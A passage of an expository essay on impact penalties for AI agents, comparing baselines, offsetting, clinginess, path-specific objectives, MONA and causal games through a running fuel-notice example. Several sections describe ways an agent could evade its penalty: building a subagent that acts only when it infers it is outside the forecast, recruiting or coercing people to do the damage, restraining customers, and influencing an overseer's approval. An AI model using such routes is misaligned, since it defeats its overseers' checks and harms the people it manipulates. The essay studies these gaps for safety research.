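Both errors can occur together. Suppose the fuel agent also dispatches the tankers, and that a missed dispatch would make a rush certain but add no other disruption. The null action then leads to 6 hours of disruption. If the agent dispatches the tanker and posts no notice, the expected disruption is 0.6 hours, and an absolute-difference penalty is 5.4 hours, all of it for disruption the agent prevented. If it dispatches the tanker and also posts a needless notice, the expected disruption is 6.8 hours, and the penalty is only 0.8. Posting the notice therefore lowers the penalty by 4.6 hours, even though it adds 6.2 hours of disruption.

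Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe policy, which doing nothing often isn't in tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna and her co-authors say in their 2020 paper that it should be what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for outcomes it didn't cause. This makes sense for a cleaning robot in a house that would carry on without it. It works less well for an agent that is already driving, since the car crashes in the comparison world only because the agent stops steering. The 2018 paper suggests a default such as following the road, but says this is hard to define without reference to the task.

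In an online exchange with Krakovna, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested using what people expected the agent to do as the baseline. This usually gives the same answer as the stepwise baseline, since we don't normally expect a particular person to step on our feet or steal our wallet. But the two can differ for driving. If we compare with a world where all the other drivers fall unconscious, causing accidents and a huge traffic jam, other people have an enormous impact on us just by continuing to drive. If we compare with what we expected, ordinary driving has almost no impact, and a driver who fell unconscious would have a large one.

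Krakovna replied that the initial-branch baseline avoids the pile-up because it compares each driver with one who never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads in that baseline would always be empty, so we would constantly feel the impact of being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a person's period of inaction should begin, since people's lives aren't divided into episodes as an agent's training is. Krakovna objected that expectations are subjective, hard to elicit, and sometimes not well defined, as when someone is surprised by a friend's behaviour but also thinks they should have expected it.

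Shah agreed that there was no clear way to put the idea into code, and offered it as an account of what people would call impactful, not as a way to prevent catastrophes. Used as a penalty, it would penalize an agent with a bad record less for the same harm. If the town expects a notice with probability 0.9 because the agent often posts needless ones, the baseline is 6.18 hours, and the penalty for another needless notice is only 0.62.

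### Going back to the start

The stepwise baseline therefore avoids offsetting but misses some delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial-branch baseline instead. To prevent unwanted offsetting, they rely on the remedy from the previous section, a reward that continues only while the task stays done. This works if the agent would lose more reward by offsetting than it would save in penalties, but Lindner and colleagues' objections still apply.

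For tasks that give rewards only occasionally, Krakovna has suggested restarting the initial-branch baseline whenever the agent gets a reward. In the Vase world, the agent gets its reward when the vase is off the belt. The new comparison world therefore starts with the vase safe, and putting it back on the belt would count as a deviation. In the door example, the agent gets its reward only at the store, so the comparison world still has the agent at home with the vase intact, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

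Each version leaves a problem unsolved in the fuel example. Suppose the agent receives a reward for every hour that customers know about the shortage. This gives it a reason not to retract a correct notice, but it doesn't protect the customers who react. If the agent locks the pumps, customers still know about the shortage, so the reward continues, and the deviation falls from 6.2 hours to 1.4. If the baseline instead restarts when the agent posts the notice, the comparison world includes the expected rush, and the agent is penalized 4.8 hours for locking the pumps. But it is also penalized 2.4 hours for the message about the next tanker, because that message reduces disruption too. Moving the branch point can't distinguish helping customers to decide from taking the decision away from them, because both are measured only as fewer hours of disruption.

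The 2020 paper proves a result about interference that seems at first to rule out locking the pumps. Its method replaces the penalty with an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. The agent gets the full reward for a future task if it can complete that task at least as quickly as a second, imaginary agent that starts from the baseline state. With the reward for the current task removed, an incentive to interfere exists if some policy earns more extra reward from the starting state than the baseline policy does. The paper proves that no policy does so in a deterministic environment, where nothing happens by chance.

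Experiments in the Sushi world are consistent with this. An agent that received the extra reward without a baseline took the dish off the belt in every episode, while one with the baseline never did. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agents averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it. But the proof concerns an agent at the start with no task. The fuel agent gains from locking the pumps only after its task has led it to post the notice, so the proof doesn't rule out that incentive.

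The proof also assumes that nothing is random. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. If the penalty compared averages, an agent could keep the person out, break the vase itself one time in ten, and match the baseline exactly. They would therefore compare the agent's behaviour with what would have happened given the same chance events, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, because any single history in a chaotic world will differ from the baseline anyway. In the previous section, this averaging lowered the fuel agent's gain from locking the pumps from 4.8 hours to 4.0.

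### An agent that restricts itself

An agent's preferences are time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit what it can do later. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong gave an example of this in an agent with the stepwise baseline. A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with one extra reward function, for reaching a red button, so the robot is penalized for any change in its ability to reach the red button. When the robot is n squares from the red button, that ability is γ<sup>n</sup>, and moving one square closer incurs a penalty of γ<sup>n−1</sup> − γ<sup>n</sup>.

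The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes near the red one, while a detour of 46 steps mostly stays further away. Suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south for a while, without using any time. The red button is to the south, so walking past it no longer makes it easier to reach. The robot is penalized once for the block and then takes the direct route without further penalty. It had no reason to go south, but it benefits from giving up the option because the penalty depends on what it could do.

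Stuart Armstrong first attributed this problem to the stepwise baseline, then found it with the other two baselines as well. In a follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), he traces it to the deviation measure. Attainable utility measures how well the agent would do under the best policy available to it, so the agent can change the result by removing some of its own options. If the measure doesn't depend on those options, as with hours of disruption, the stepwise penalty is an ordinary reward based on the previous and current states, and the agent has no reason to restrict itself.

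Armstrong notes that a modeller can describe the robot's lost option as a change in the state of the world instead of a change in its list of actions. The agent then counts as time-consistent, although it behaves the same way. A reader questioned whether a robot could have a free action that its own model leaves out, and thought this added a separate error to the example. Krakovna agreed that all three baselines can produce the behaviour, but thought the behaviour was sometimes welcome, because an agent might give up general power and keep only the narrow abilities its task needs.

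### Handing the work to another agent

Armstrong's other objection concerns subagents, which are agents that the first agent builds or starts. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that a subagent completely defeats the stepwise baseline if there are no rollouts. After creating the subagent, the agent takes the null action forever. The actual and comparison worlds are then identical at every step, because the subagent acts in both, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. For example, the fuel agent could start a second program that posts notices, and every notice and every rush would then appear in both worlds.

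This holds for any deviation measure, but with the initial-branch baseline the result depends on the measure. If the measure records facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange, using a subagent doesn't change the penalty, because the comparison world contains neither agent's effects. For example, the penalty for the fuel notices would be the same whichever program posted them.

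Krakovna replied that this was another case of the delayed effects problem and that rollouts would solve it. When the agent creates the subagent, only one of the two forecasts includes the subagent's later actions, so the agent is penalized at that point. It avoids the penalty in Armstrong's example only because the extra reward counts the agent's own visits to the red button and the subagent never goes there. The designer could choose extra rewards that any subagent would trigger, such as one for reaching any state other than the state before the subagent was created.

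Armstrong had several answers. One was that rollouts in effect give the subagent an initial-branch baseline that starts when the agent creates it, so a rule against gaining the power to do something becomes a rule against actually doing it. In an earlier version of the example, the subagent could not press the red button but could gain the ability to teleport. Armstrong's comment on the post also says that Krakovna's proposal requires a general definition of a subagent, which may be impossible. And penalizing the creation of a subagent isn't enough. The agent incurs that penalty only once, and designers have to set the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, so creating a subagent could incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task.

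Krakovna answered that the designer only needs to identify the state before the subagent exists, not the subagent itself, but accepted that the comparison of costs matters. On the winding road, the agent even has a reason to create a subagent, because it may be penalized at every bend if it steers for itself but is penalized only once if it lets a subagent steer.

Armstrong then described a way around the rollouts. The agent programs the subagent to leave the measured values unchanged as long as the agent does exactly what the forecast assumes, so the forecast shows no difference. The agent then takes some other harmless action, from which the subagent can infer that it is not in the forecast and is free to act. This requires an action that the subagent can distinguish from the null action, with almost no downside for the agent, and a subagent capable enough to keep every measured value where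 it should be. Armstrong's argument is theoretical, so it shows a gap in the penalty, but not that a trained agent would find it.

Naiff and Goel note that an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a subagent. The fuel agent might convince a local radio presenter to broadcast warnings every morning, then say nothing more itself. Once the presenter has agreed, the agent isn't penalized for the broadcasts unless the comparison uses rollouts. With rollouts, the penalty depends on how well the agent's model predicts the presenter.

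## Should a person's reaction be charged to the agent?

The radio presenter chooses to broadcast the fuel agent's warnings every morning, and each customer who then drives to the pumps chooses to go. An initial-branch baseline, or a stepwise one with rollouts, charges the agent for both choices. A designer could instead attribute people's choices to them and charge the agent only for its other effects. Alexander Turner's 2018 post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* tries to work out how to do this, and concludes that either rule gives the agent a reason to treat people badly.

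### Three schemes for a human and a machine

Turner models the situation as a stochastic game, in which the state changes at each step depending on the players' actions and partly on chance. The players are a human H, who can stand for everyone else in the world, and a machine M. Each has a policy, π<sub>H</sub> or π<sub>M</sub>, and M can always take the null action. The set effects(π<sub>H</sub>, π<sub>M</sub>) contains the immediate and long-term side effects that follow when both carry out their policies. The task is to find which of these effects M is responsible for. Turner assumes that M can identify every relevant person and predict perfectly what they and the world will do.

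The one-off scheme is meant for a game with a single turn. It charges M for

effects(π<sub>H</sub>, π<sub>M</sub>) − effects(π<sub>H</sub>, ∅),

where ∅ means that M does nothing. The subtraction removes everything that would have happened anyway. Since H has no chance to see M's move and answer it, the remaining effects are all M's.

In a longer game, H can respond. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left, and H then decides to break it. If M had done nothing, H would have left the vase alone, so the one-off scheme charges M for the breakage. Turner objects that this ignores H's right to change their mind.

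The stationary iterative scheme changes what H does in the comparison world. M does nothing there, but H acts as if they had watched M carry out its plan. This suits games in which earlier moves never affect which actions are available later or what those actions do. Turner imagines H and M facing a set of buttons with harmful effects. If M presses one and H reacts by pressing another, H also presses that second button in the comparison world. Its effects occur in both worlds and cancel out, so M is penalized only for the effects of its own button.

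But this scheme also fails with the vase, because H can break it only after M has pushed it. In the comparison world, H tries to break a vase that nobody has moved, and can't. The breakage happens only in the actual world, so the scheme charges M for it.

The iterative scheme checks M's plan one step at a time to account for moves that depend on earlier ones. For each step t, M runs two simulations. In one it follows the plan up to and including step t and then does nothing, and in the other it stops one step earlier. Turner first considered charging M for every effect that occurs only in the longer simulation. But if M pushes a vase off a table and catches it, the vase breaks in the simulation where M stops after the push, so M would be charged for a breakage that never happened. The final version counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same time step, when M completes its plan.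 Turner explained in the comments that both simulations keep running after M stops, so M is charged once for each of its own delayed effects.

Whether this avoids penalizing M for the broken vase depends on what H knows in the simulations. In the pair that tests the push, if H reacted to the push in the longer simulation, the vase would break only there, and M would again be penalized for it. H therefore has to act in both simulations as if H hasn't yet seen M's latest step. The vase then stays whole in both, and only its position differs. In the next pair, H has seen the push and breaks the vase in both simulations. The breakage cancels out, so M is penalized only for moving the vase.

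### Restraining people or using them

A penalty that includes people's reactions leads to clinginess, as with the fuel agent and the locked pumps. Krakovna gave a more extreme example in the comments. If an agent deflects an asteroid that would have wiped people out, everything people do afterwards departs from the baseline, in which everyone is dead, so the agent has a reason to offset all of it.

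The iterative scheme removes this incentive but creates one for scapegoating, in which M avoids the penalty by getting H to do the damage. Turner describes two ways this could happen. An agent that is walled off from the human could threaten them with a terrible outcome unless they carry out its plan, and one that shares their world could coerce them more directly. The fuel agent could simply ask the presenter to warn the town, because the scheme attributes the broadcast to the presenter and does not penalize the agent for it.

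Turner saw this as a trade-off that impact measures may be unable to avoid. At one extreme, the agent is responsible for everything that follows from its actions and has an incentive to keep people still. At the other, the designer assumes that people cannot be corrupted. To find a point in between, the designer has to distinguish influence from coercion. Turner asked how a measure could distinguish, without value judgements, between a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase and one that does something after which the person decides to break it.

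Many cases fall in between. Turner lists several ways a person could bring about a forest fire: lighting it, persuading someone else to light it, unintentionally but perhaps predictably inciting someone to light it, and setting off a long chain of events that ends with someone lighting it. None of these fires would have happened without the first person's action, so a simple comparison with inaction can't separate the cases. Courts do separate them, but partly by judging how free the second person's choice was.

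Krakovna doubted that counting people's reactions against an agent must lead it to restrain them, because restraining people is itself a large effect. Whether that effect deters the agent depends on the deviation measure. Let c be the deviation, in hours, that the measure adds when the agent stops customers from buying. Under the initial-branch baseline, locking the pumps after the notice lowers the deviation by 4.8 − c hours. A measure that counts only hours of disruption has c = 0, so the agent gains the full 4.8. If the measure counts the loss of people's freedom to buy as more than 4.8 hours, the agent has no reason to lock the pumps. It might still prefer gentler restraint, such as a private message telling each customer to stay at home, if the measure adds little for that.

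Turner replied that it was unclear how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset. A measure that counts people failing to do what they would have done will probably also count them doing something new, so the locked pumps and the rush would both add to the deviation.

Krakovna suggested that the real trade-off might be between offsetting and manipulation. The initial-branch baseline encourages offsetting, while the stepwise baseline without rollouts does not penalize manipulation. She wondered whether some combination of the two baselines could avoid both problems.

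### Restraint before the action

In a later exchange with Turner, Krakovna distinguished two kinds of clinginess. Ex post clinginess means stopping people from reacting to something the agent has already done. Ex ante clinginess means choosing or preparing an action so that people will react less. A stepwise baseline with rollouts removes the incentive for only the ex post kind. The forecast for the original action includes people's reactions, so the agent still gains by reducing them beforehand.

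The fuel example shows the difference. Suppose the forecasts run past the rush and the penalty uses absolute differences in expected hours.

| What the agent does | Charge at each step | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the notice | 6.2 | 6.2 hours |
| Posts the notice, then locks the pumps | 6.2 + 4.8 | 11 hours |
| Locks the pumps, then posts the notice | 0.6 + 2 | 2.6 hours |
| Posts a calmer notice, with a 0.3 chance of a rush | 3.8 | 3.8 hours |

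Locking the pumps after posting the notice raises the total charge, but locking them first lowers it, because the notice adds only 2 hours when nobody can act on it. The agent reduces its charge by 3.6 hours by removing the customers' choice before they know about it.

The last row shows why Krakovna thought ex ante clinginess was desirable overall. The incentive that leads the agent to word the notice carefully also discourages it from causing harm through long chains of other people's actions. Turner agreed that a reasonable person would show this restraint, but worried about plans in which the agent limits people's reactions in advance as much as it can. In the table, the agent does better by locking the pumps than by finding calmer words.

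As a remedy, Turner proposes a further penalty on any step that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. Locking the pumps doesn't help to inform customers, so the penalty would apply. But if the operator had told the agent to keep the stations from running dry, locking the pumps would directly serve that goal, and the penalty wouldn't apply.

### Leaving people's reactions out of the score

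Designers can also score the agent so that it neither gains nor loses by what people do. Jessica Taylor proposed a version of this in 2016, in which an agent maximizes a quantity while ignoring any effect it has through a chosen channel. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the idea to sequences of actions in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers would rather give a recommender system no incentive to encourage any political beliefs than specify which ones it should encourage.

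To say when an agent has such a reason, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts these paths in the calculation of the score, although they still exist in the world:

1. The designer marks some variables as delicate.
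2. The designer chooses a default action, ideally from a policy that people trust.
3. A model forecasts how the delicate variables would develop after the default action.
4. The agent scores each action it could take by the reward it would bring if the delicate variables followed that forecast while everything else responded to the action.

Let a be the agent's action, ā the default action, U the reward, and Z<sub>a</sub> and Z<sub>ā</sub> the delicate variables as they would be after a and ā respectively. The agent maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z<sub>ā</sub>), whereas an ordinary agent would maximize the expected value of U(a, Z<sub>a</sub>).

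In the fuel example, the delicate variable is whether customers rush, and the default is silence. The score therefore assumes a 0.1 chance of a rush even when the agent posts the notice. The expected disruption with the notice is 2 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.8 hours, and without it 0.6, so the charge is

2 + 8 × 0.1 − 0.6 = 2.2 hours.

The notice adds 2 hours on the nine days in ten when customers would have carried on as usual, and 4 hours on the day when they would have rushed anyway. Turner's schemes give comparable figures if we translate his sets of effects into expected hours:

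| Method | Chance of a rush with the notice | Chance of a rush without it | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off scheme | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.2 hours |
| Stationary iterative scheme | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 hours |
| Iterative scheme, path-specific objective | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 hours |

The iterative scheme and the path-specific objective agree because both are calculated as if customers hadn't responded to the notice, but they handle scapegoating differently. Turner's scheme subtracts H's effects from the penalty but leaves the agent's reward alone, so the agent can still benefit from what it gets people to do. A path-specific objective also removes that benefit. If the presenter's choices are marked as delicate, the score is calculated as if the presenter stays quiet, so the agent gets no reward for customers who hear the news on the radio. It also gains nothing by locking the pumps, because the score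 uses the same 0.1 chance of a rush whether they are open or shut. This works only if the designer marks the right variables. If the presenter isn't marked, the agent is again rewarded for recruiting the presenter.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. The method marks the person's position as delicate and scores the agent as if the person stayed on the path. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. The researchers also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, which sometimes sends the person into the river by accident. The agent then takes the short way, since the person no longer blocks it. Farquhar and colleagues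 regard this flexibility as an advantage, though the objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

The paper suggests three ways to forecast the delicate variables, and this forecast is also a baseline. The preferred way is to simulate a trusted default policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the variables usually develop, or hold them at their starting values. In the fuel example, simulating silence gives the charge of 2.2 hours, and holding customers at "no rush" gives 2. The forecast must not depend on the agent's own action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

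### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to influence people may still influence them by accident. Suppose the fuel agent can choose between the calmer notice, with its 0.3 chance of a rush, and an alarming one that raises the chance to 0.9. The expected disruption is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 hours with the alarming notice and 4.4 with the calmer one. A path-specific objective charges 2.2 hours for either, whereas a penalty on the total effect would charge 8.6 hours for the alarming notice and 3.8 for the calmer one. If slightly more people read the alarming notice, and the agent's reward depends on the number of readers, an agent with the path-specific objective will choose that notice. It isn't trying to start a rush, but its score doesn't penalize the higher chance of one.

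Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. But they also describe how stability could fail. A recommender designed only to show interesting content will radicalize a user if the content that user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalizing. They think stability is hard to prove, though a single bad example can disprove it.

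Their own experiment simulated an unstable system in which a recommender showed ten types of article to ten types of user. Users clicked according to their preferences, those who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. Every ten steps, the training method replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful ones, which rewarded recommenders that made their users predictable. The researchers marked users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

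Over 100 runs, three versions of the path-specific objective all slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and little effect on loyalty. The version that simulated a default policy of recommending articles at random did slightly better than the others. None stopped the drift. Even a random recommender changed users' preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed people the same topics more often.

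In that simulation, a rival method that moved recommenders between groups of users ended up increasing the drift in users' preferences. It reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and that accuracy was enough to make preferences drift further.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) measured deliberate influence on real people by comparing how they rated their options before and after discussing financial or emotional decisions with different AI agents. The groups started with similar ratings. After talking with manipulative agents, people rated the best option lower and the harmful ones higher. Yet they judged those agents about as favourably as other participants judged theirs. Asking users whether an agent had influenced them would therefore have revealed little, so the researchers needed the other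 groups as a baseline. The result supports the view that people's preferences can be deliberately influenced, but it doesn't show how stable those preferences are when nobody is trying to change them.

A more recent method removes incentives by limiting how far ahead the agent looks, so the designer doesn't have to mark anything as delicate. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, and any foresight has to come from the overseer. The paper uses the same diagrams as Farquhar and colleagues to prove that the agent has a control incentive over the current state and rewards, but not over later ones. An ordinary agent also has a control incentive over later states and rewards.

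A fuel agent trained this way would have no incentive to affect a rush that comes hours after its notice, and nobody would need to forecast what customers would do without a notice. The agent would word the notice carefully only if the overseer foresaw the rush and withheld approval. The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval, so it could now gain by influencing the overseer.

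### How people would have changed anyway

Path-specific objectives exclude changes in people. The designer can instead compare those changes with the ones that would have happened without the agent. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this for recommenders, which can raise engagement by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A starting-state baseline would attribute every change of taste to the recommender, so the researchers used "natural" preference changes as the baseline. Ideally, these are the changes that would occur if users could see and absorb all the available content and had full control over what they became. No such users exist to provide data, so the researchers approximated the baseline with the preferences that people would develop with a recommender that shows items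 at random.

Their measure of distance takes the value of each item a user chose to the user as they are now, and subtracts its value to the user as they would otherwise have been. If a recommender turns someone into a fan of conspiracy videos and then supplies those videos, the first value is high and the second is low, so the distance is large. If a recommender serves tastes the user would have had anyway, the distance is close to zero.

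The experiments used simulated users because real users' true preferences can't be observed. The simulation represented each preference as a direction on a circle. All users' preferences started near 130 degrees. At two other points, users' choices became less random, which gave a recommender an incentive to push them there. The researchers trained some recommenders to maximize immediate engagement and others to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. They also trained versions with two added terms in the objective, one valuing the chosen items by the user's starting preferences and the other by the user's natural preferences. The engagement term and the two added terms had equal weight.

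| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender gathered users at one spot on the circle, in the opposite direction from their natural drift. It produced the highest engagement, but users would have disliked what it showed them had they drifted naturally. Its distance from the natural shifts was 8.58 (7.49 + 1.09). The penalty reduced the distance to 0.71 and lowered engagement by about 30%. The short-sighted recommender also pushed users towards that spot, though less strongly, so limiting how far a system looks ahead didn't remove its influence.

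These figures rely on knowing exactly how users change. In practice, researchers would have to learn this from records of what users saw and chose, so they also trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of that kind. For a far-sighted recommender without a penalty, the model's estimates of the three values added up to 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. With a penalty, the estimated total was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but made the manipulative one, which had no penalty, look about twice as good as it was, a dangerous error in a safety check.

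Some improvement in the totals was to be expected, since the penalized recommenders trained on the same three values that the researchers used to judge them. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that it rewarded manipulation, and they note that real settings may not. Still, the experiment shows that a platform can calculate a baseline for people's preferences from data it already has, if the model of how people choose is roughly right.

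This approach also penalizes accidental influence, which a path-specific objective misses. If a recommender changes users without any incentive to, the items those users choose still score badly by their natural preferences. But the approach also penalizes good changes, such as introducing someone to jazz and giving them a lasting pleasure they wouldn't have found by chance. The researchers accept this because they treat natural shifts only as changes they trust, without claiming that all others are bad.

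### Which changes in people are acceptable?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, casts doubt on whether any baseline for preferences can settle what an agent should do. In one example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracies. At first, Bob would rate being shown one at −100. After the first showing changes him, he rates each further one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will choose to influence him if it has more than two steps, because his later ratings outweigh the first.

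Judging everything by Bob's starting preferences avoids this, but it fails if he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start. The system would then keep showing him conspiracy theories permanently and might prevent him from changing his mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this worry to whole societies. If many people use assistants that hold them to their past preferences, the assistants could slow the development of a society's values.

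Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, and found that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction by the standards of every person Bob might become. They also point out that the numbers in Bob's story would fit another story in which the influence seems welcome, such as one where the system encourages someone to take up exercise that they dislike at first and later value. A designer therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which influence to penalize.

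Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a system following the cautious rule would often do nothing, because inaction always passes. They regard influence on people's preferences as neither bad nor avoidable, and propose to limit it. The designer compares how preferences change under the system's policy with how they change under a reference policy, and allows the difference up to a fixed limit. This is close to the natural-shift penalty, except that it caps the difference instead of penalizing it. They offer the proposal as a sketch to build on, and someone must still choose the reference policy and the limit.

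Their model also separates the agent's action from the way designers present it, which matters when attributing people's reactions. Suppose the fuel company's designers decide that every notice will appear in red capitals, and some customers rush only because of the red. Comparing posting a notice with staying silent attributes those customers' reaction to the agent, although the agent did not choose the colour. To find the designers' share, one has to keep the notice the same and change only how it looks.

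## In the comparison world, do other people keep their plans?

Suppose a broken connection stops the fuel agent's notice from going out one Friday. Customers see no notice and respond according to their old rule, and the chance of a rush is 0.1. Now suppose instead that the operator announced on Monday that the agent would never post again. The agent posts nothing on Friday in either case, but after the announcement customers follow a new rule.

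A person's decision rule corresponds to an agent's policy. The customers' rule gives a 0.6 chance of a rush after a notice and a 0.1 chance without one. Calculating the total effect as 6.2 hours assumes that this rule stays the same whatever the agent does. This assumption is reasonable for the broken connection but doubtful for the announcement.

### Decision rules as variables

In an ordinary structural causal model, an intervention on the notice by definition leaves the equation for the customers' behaviour unchanged. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) allows decision rules to change by giving each one its own variable. Its "causal games" are diagrams of chance events, several agents' decisions, and each agent's payoffs. An arrow runs from one rule to another when the best choice of the second depends on the first. In the fuel example, an arrow would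 run from the agent's policy to the customers' rule, because what customers should infer from silence depends on when the agent would have issued a notice.

An analyst can intervene at two levels. A post-policy intervention sets an action after everyone has chosen their rules, so other people respond only to what they observe. To compute its effects, the analyst solves the game and then alters the result. A pre-policy intervention makes a change that people know about before they choose their rules, so they can choose different ones. In this case, the analyst alters the game before solving it. Hammond and colleagues stress that the two interventions differ in what people know, not in the order of events.

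Solving a game requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of decision rules in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The framework also allows for people who settle for a nearly optimal choice.

### Sending a worker to university

The paper's main example is a worker who hopes to be hired by a firm. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system can see whether the worker went, but not whether the worker is lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

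| Who goes to university | Chance of a job with university | Chance of a job without it | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Half of hard workers, no lazy ones | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody | 1 | At most 3/5 | 3.5 |

Suppose nobody goes to university. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates has no effect on its profits, and that rule might be to reject them all. If it is, what would happen to a worker who did go depends on whether the firm would keep to its rule.

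If someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm's hiring rule stays the same. If that untested rule is to reject graduates, the worker gets no job and ends up with −1.5, the average loss from attending. If the rule is to hire graduates, the worker ends up with 3.5. Hammond and colleagues give both figures as answers to the post-policy question, and a firm that hires some graduates at random would produce a figure in between.

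If the firm knows that the worker will go to university whatever their temperament, it chooses its hiring rule again. A degree now carries no information about the worker. Hiring gives the firm 0.5 on average (half of 3 minus half of 2) and rejecting gives it −0.5, so it hires and the worker gets 3.5. Compared with the original payoff of 5, the worker loses 6.5 by going to university if the firm keeps a rule of rejecting graduates, and 1.5 if the firm chooses again.

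A lottery for university places has a similar effect. The firm knows that the draw does not depend on temperament, so it hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 minus half of 1.5, or 4.25.

For questions about a particular past case, the analyst must also decide which rules carry over to the comparison world. The simplest approach, which the paper uses in its main text, is to work out every rule afresh. The analyst can instead keep any rule that the change could not have influenced, which preserves more of what they have learned about the people involved.

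The analyst must also decide how much a person's observed choice reveals about what they would have done in another situation. Hammond and colleagues treat the randomness in a person's choices as independent from one situation to the next. For the day with a notice, a rush and 10 hours of disruption, this assumption is why the notice's effect came out as 9.4 hours instead of 9.

### When only some people know

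Real changes often fall between these two cases because some people hear about them and others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to cover this by arranging the changes in stages. At each stage, the people who will learn nothing more choose their rules, the analyst fixes those rules, and the next change follows. The calculation is intractable in general, and the paper demonstrates it only on small games.

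One of these is the prisoner's dilemma. If Alice and Bob both cooperate with each other, each serves one year in jail. If both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five. In equilibrium both defect and serve a total of four years. The authorities then decide to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. She now sees two possible equilibria, and the paper assumes that she cooperates half the time. Bob still defects. Together they serve five years if she cooperates and four if she defects, so the offer raises their expected total from four years to 4.5. If Bob had also known about the offer, both could have cooperated and gone free.

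A second game shows one action helping or hurting the same person depending on who knows about it. A leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader openly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the commitment is secret, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 for the secret case, but their own payoffs give 1.)

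An operator who switches off the fuel agent and tells only the station managers creates the same kind of mixture. The managers can prepare for a rush that no one will announce. Customers still take the lack of a warning as good news, although no one is there now to give one.

### Silence can be a message

The null action can be physically unsafe, as it is for a car on a winding road. People can also draw conclusions from it. In the job market example, staying out of university is a null action, but the probability of then getting a job is 1, 4/5 or at most 3/5, depending on what the firm has come to expect.

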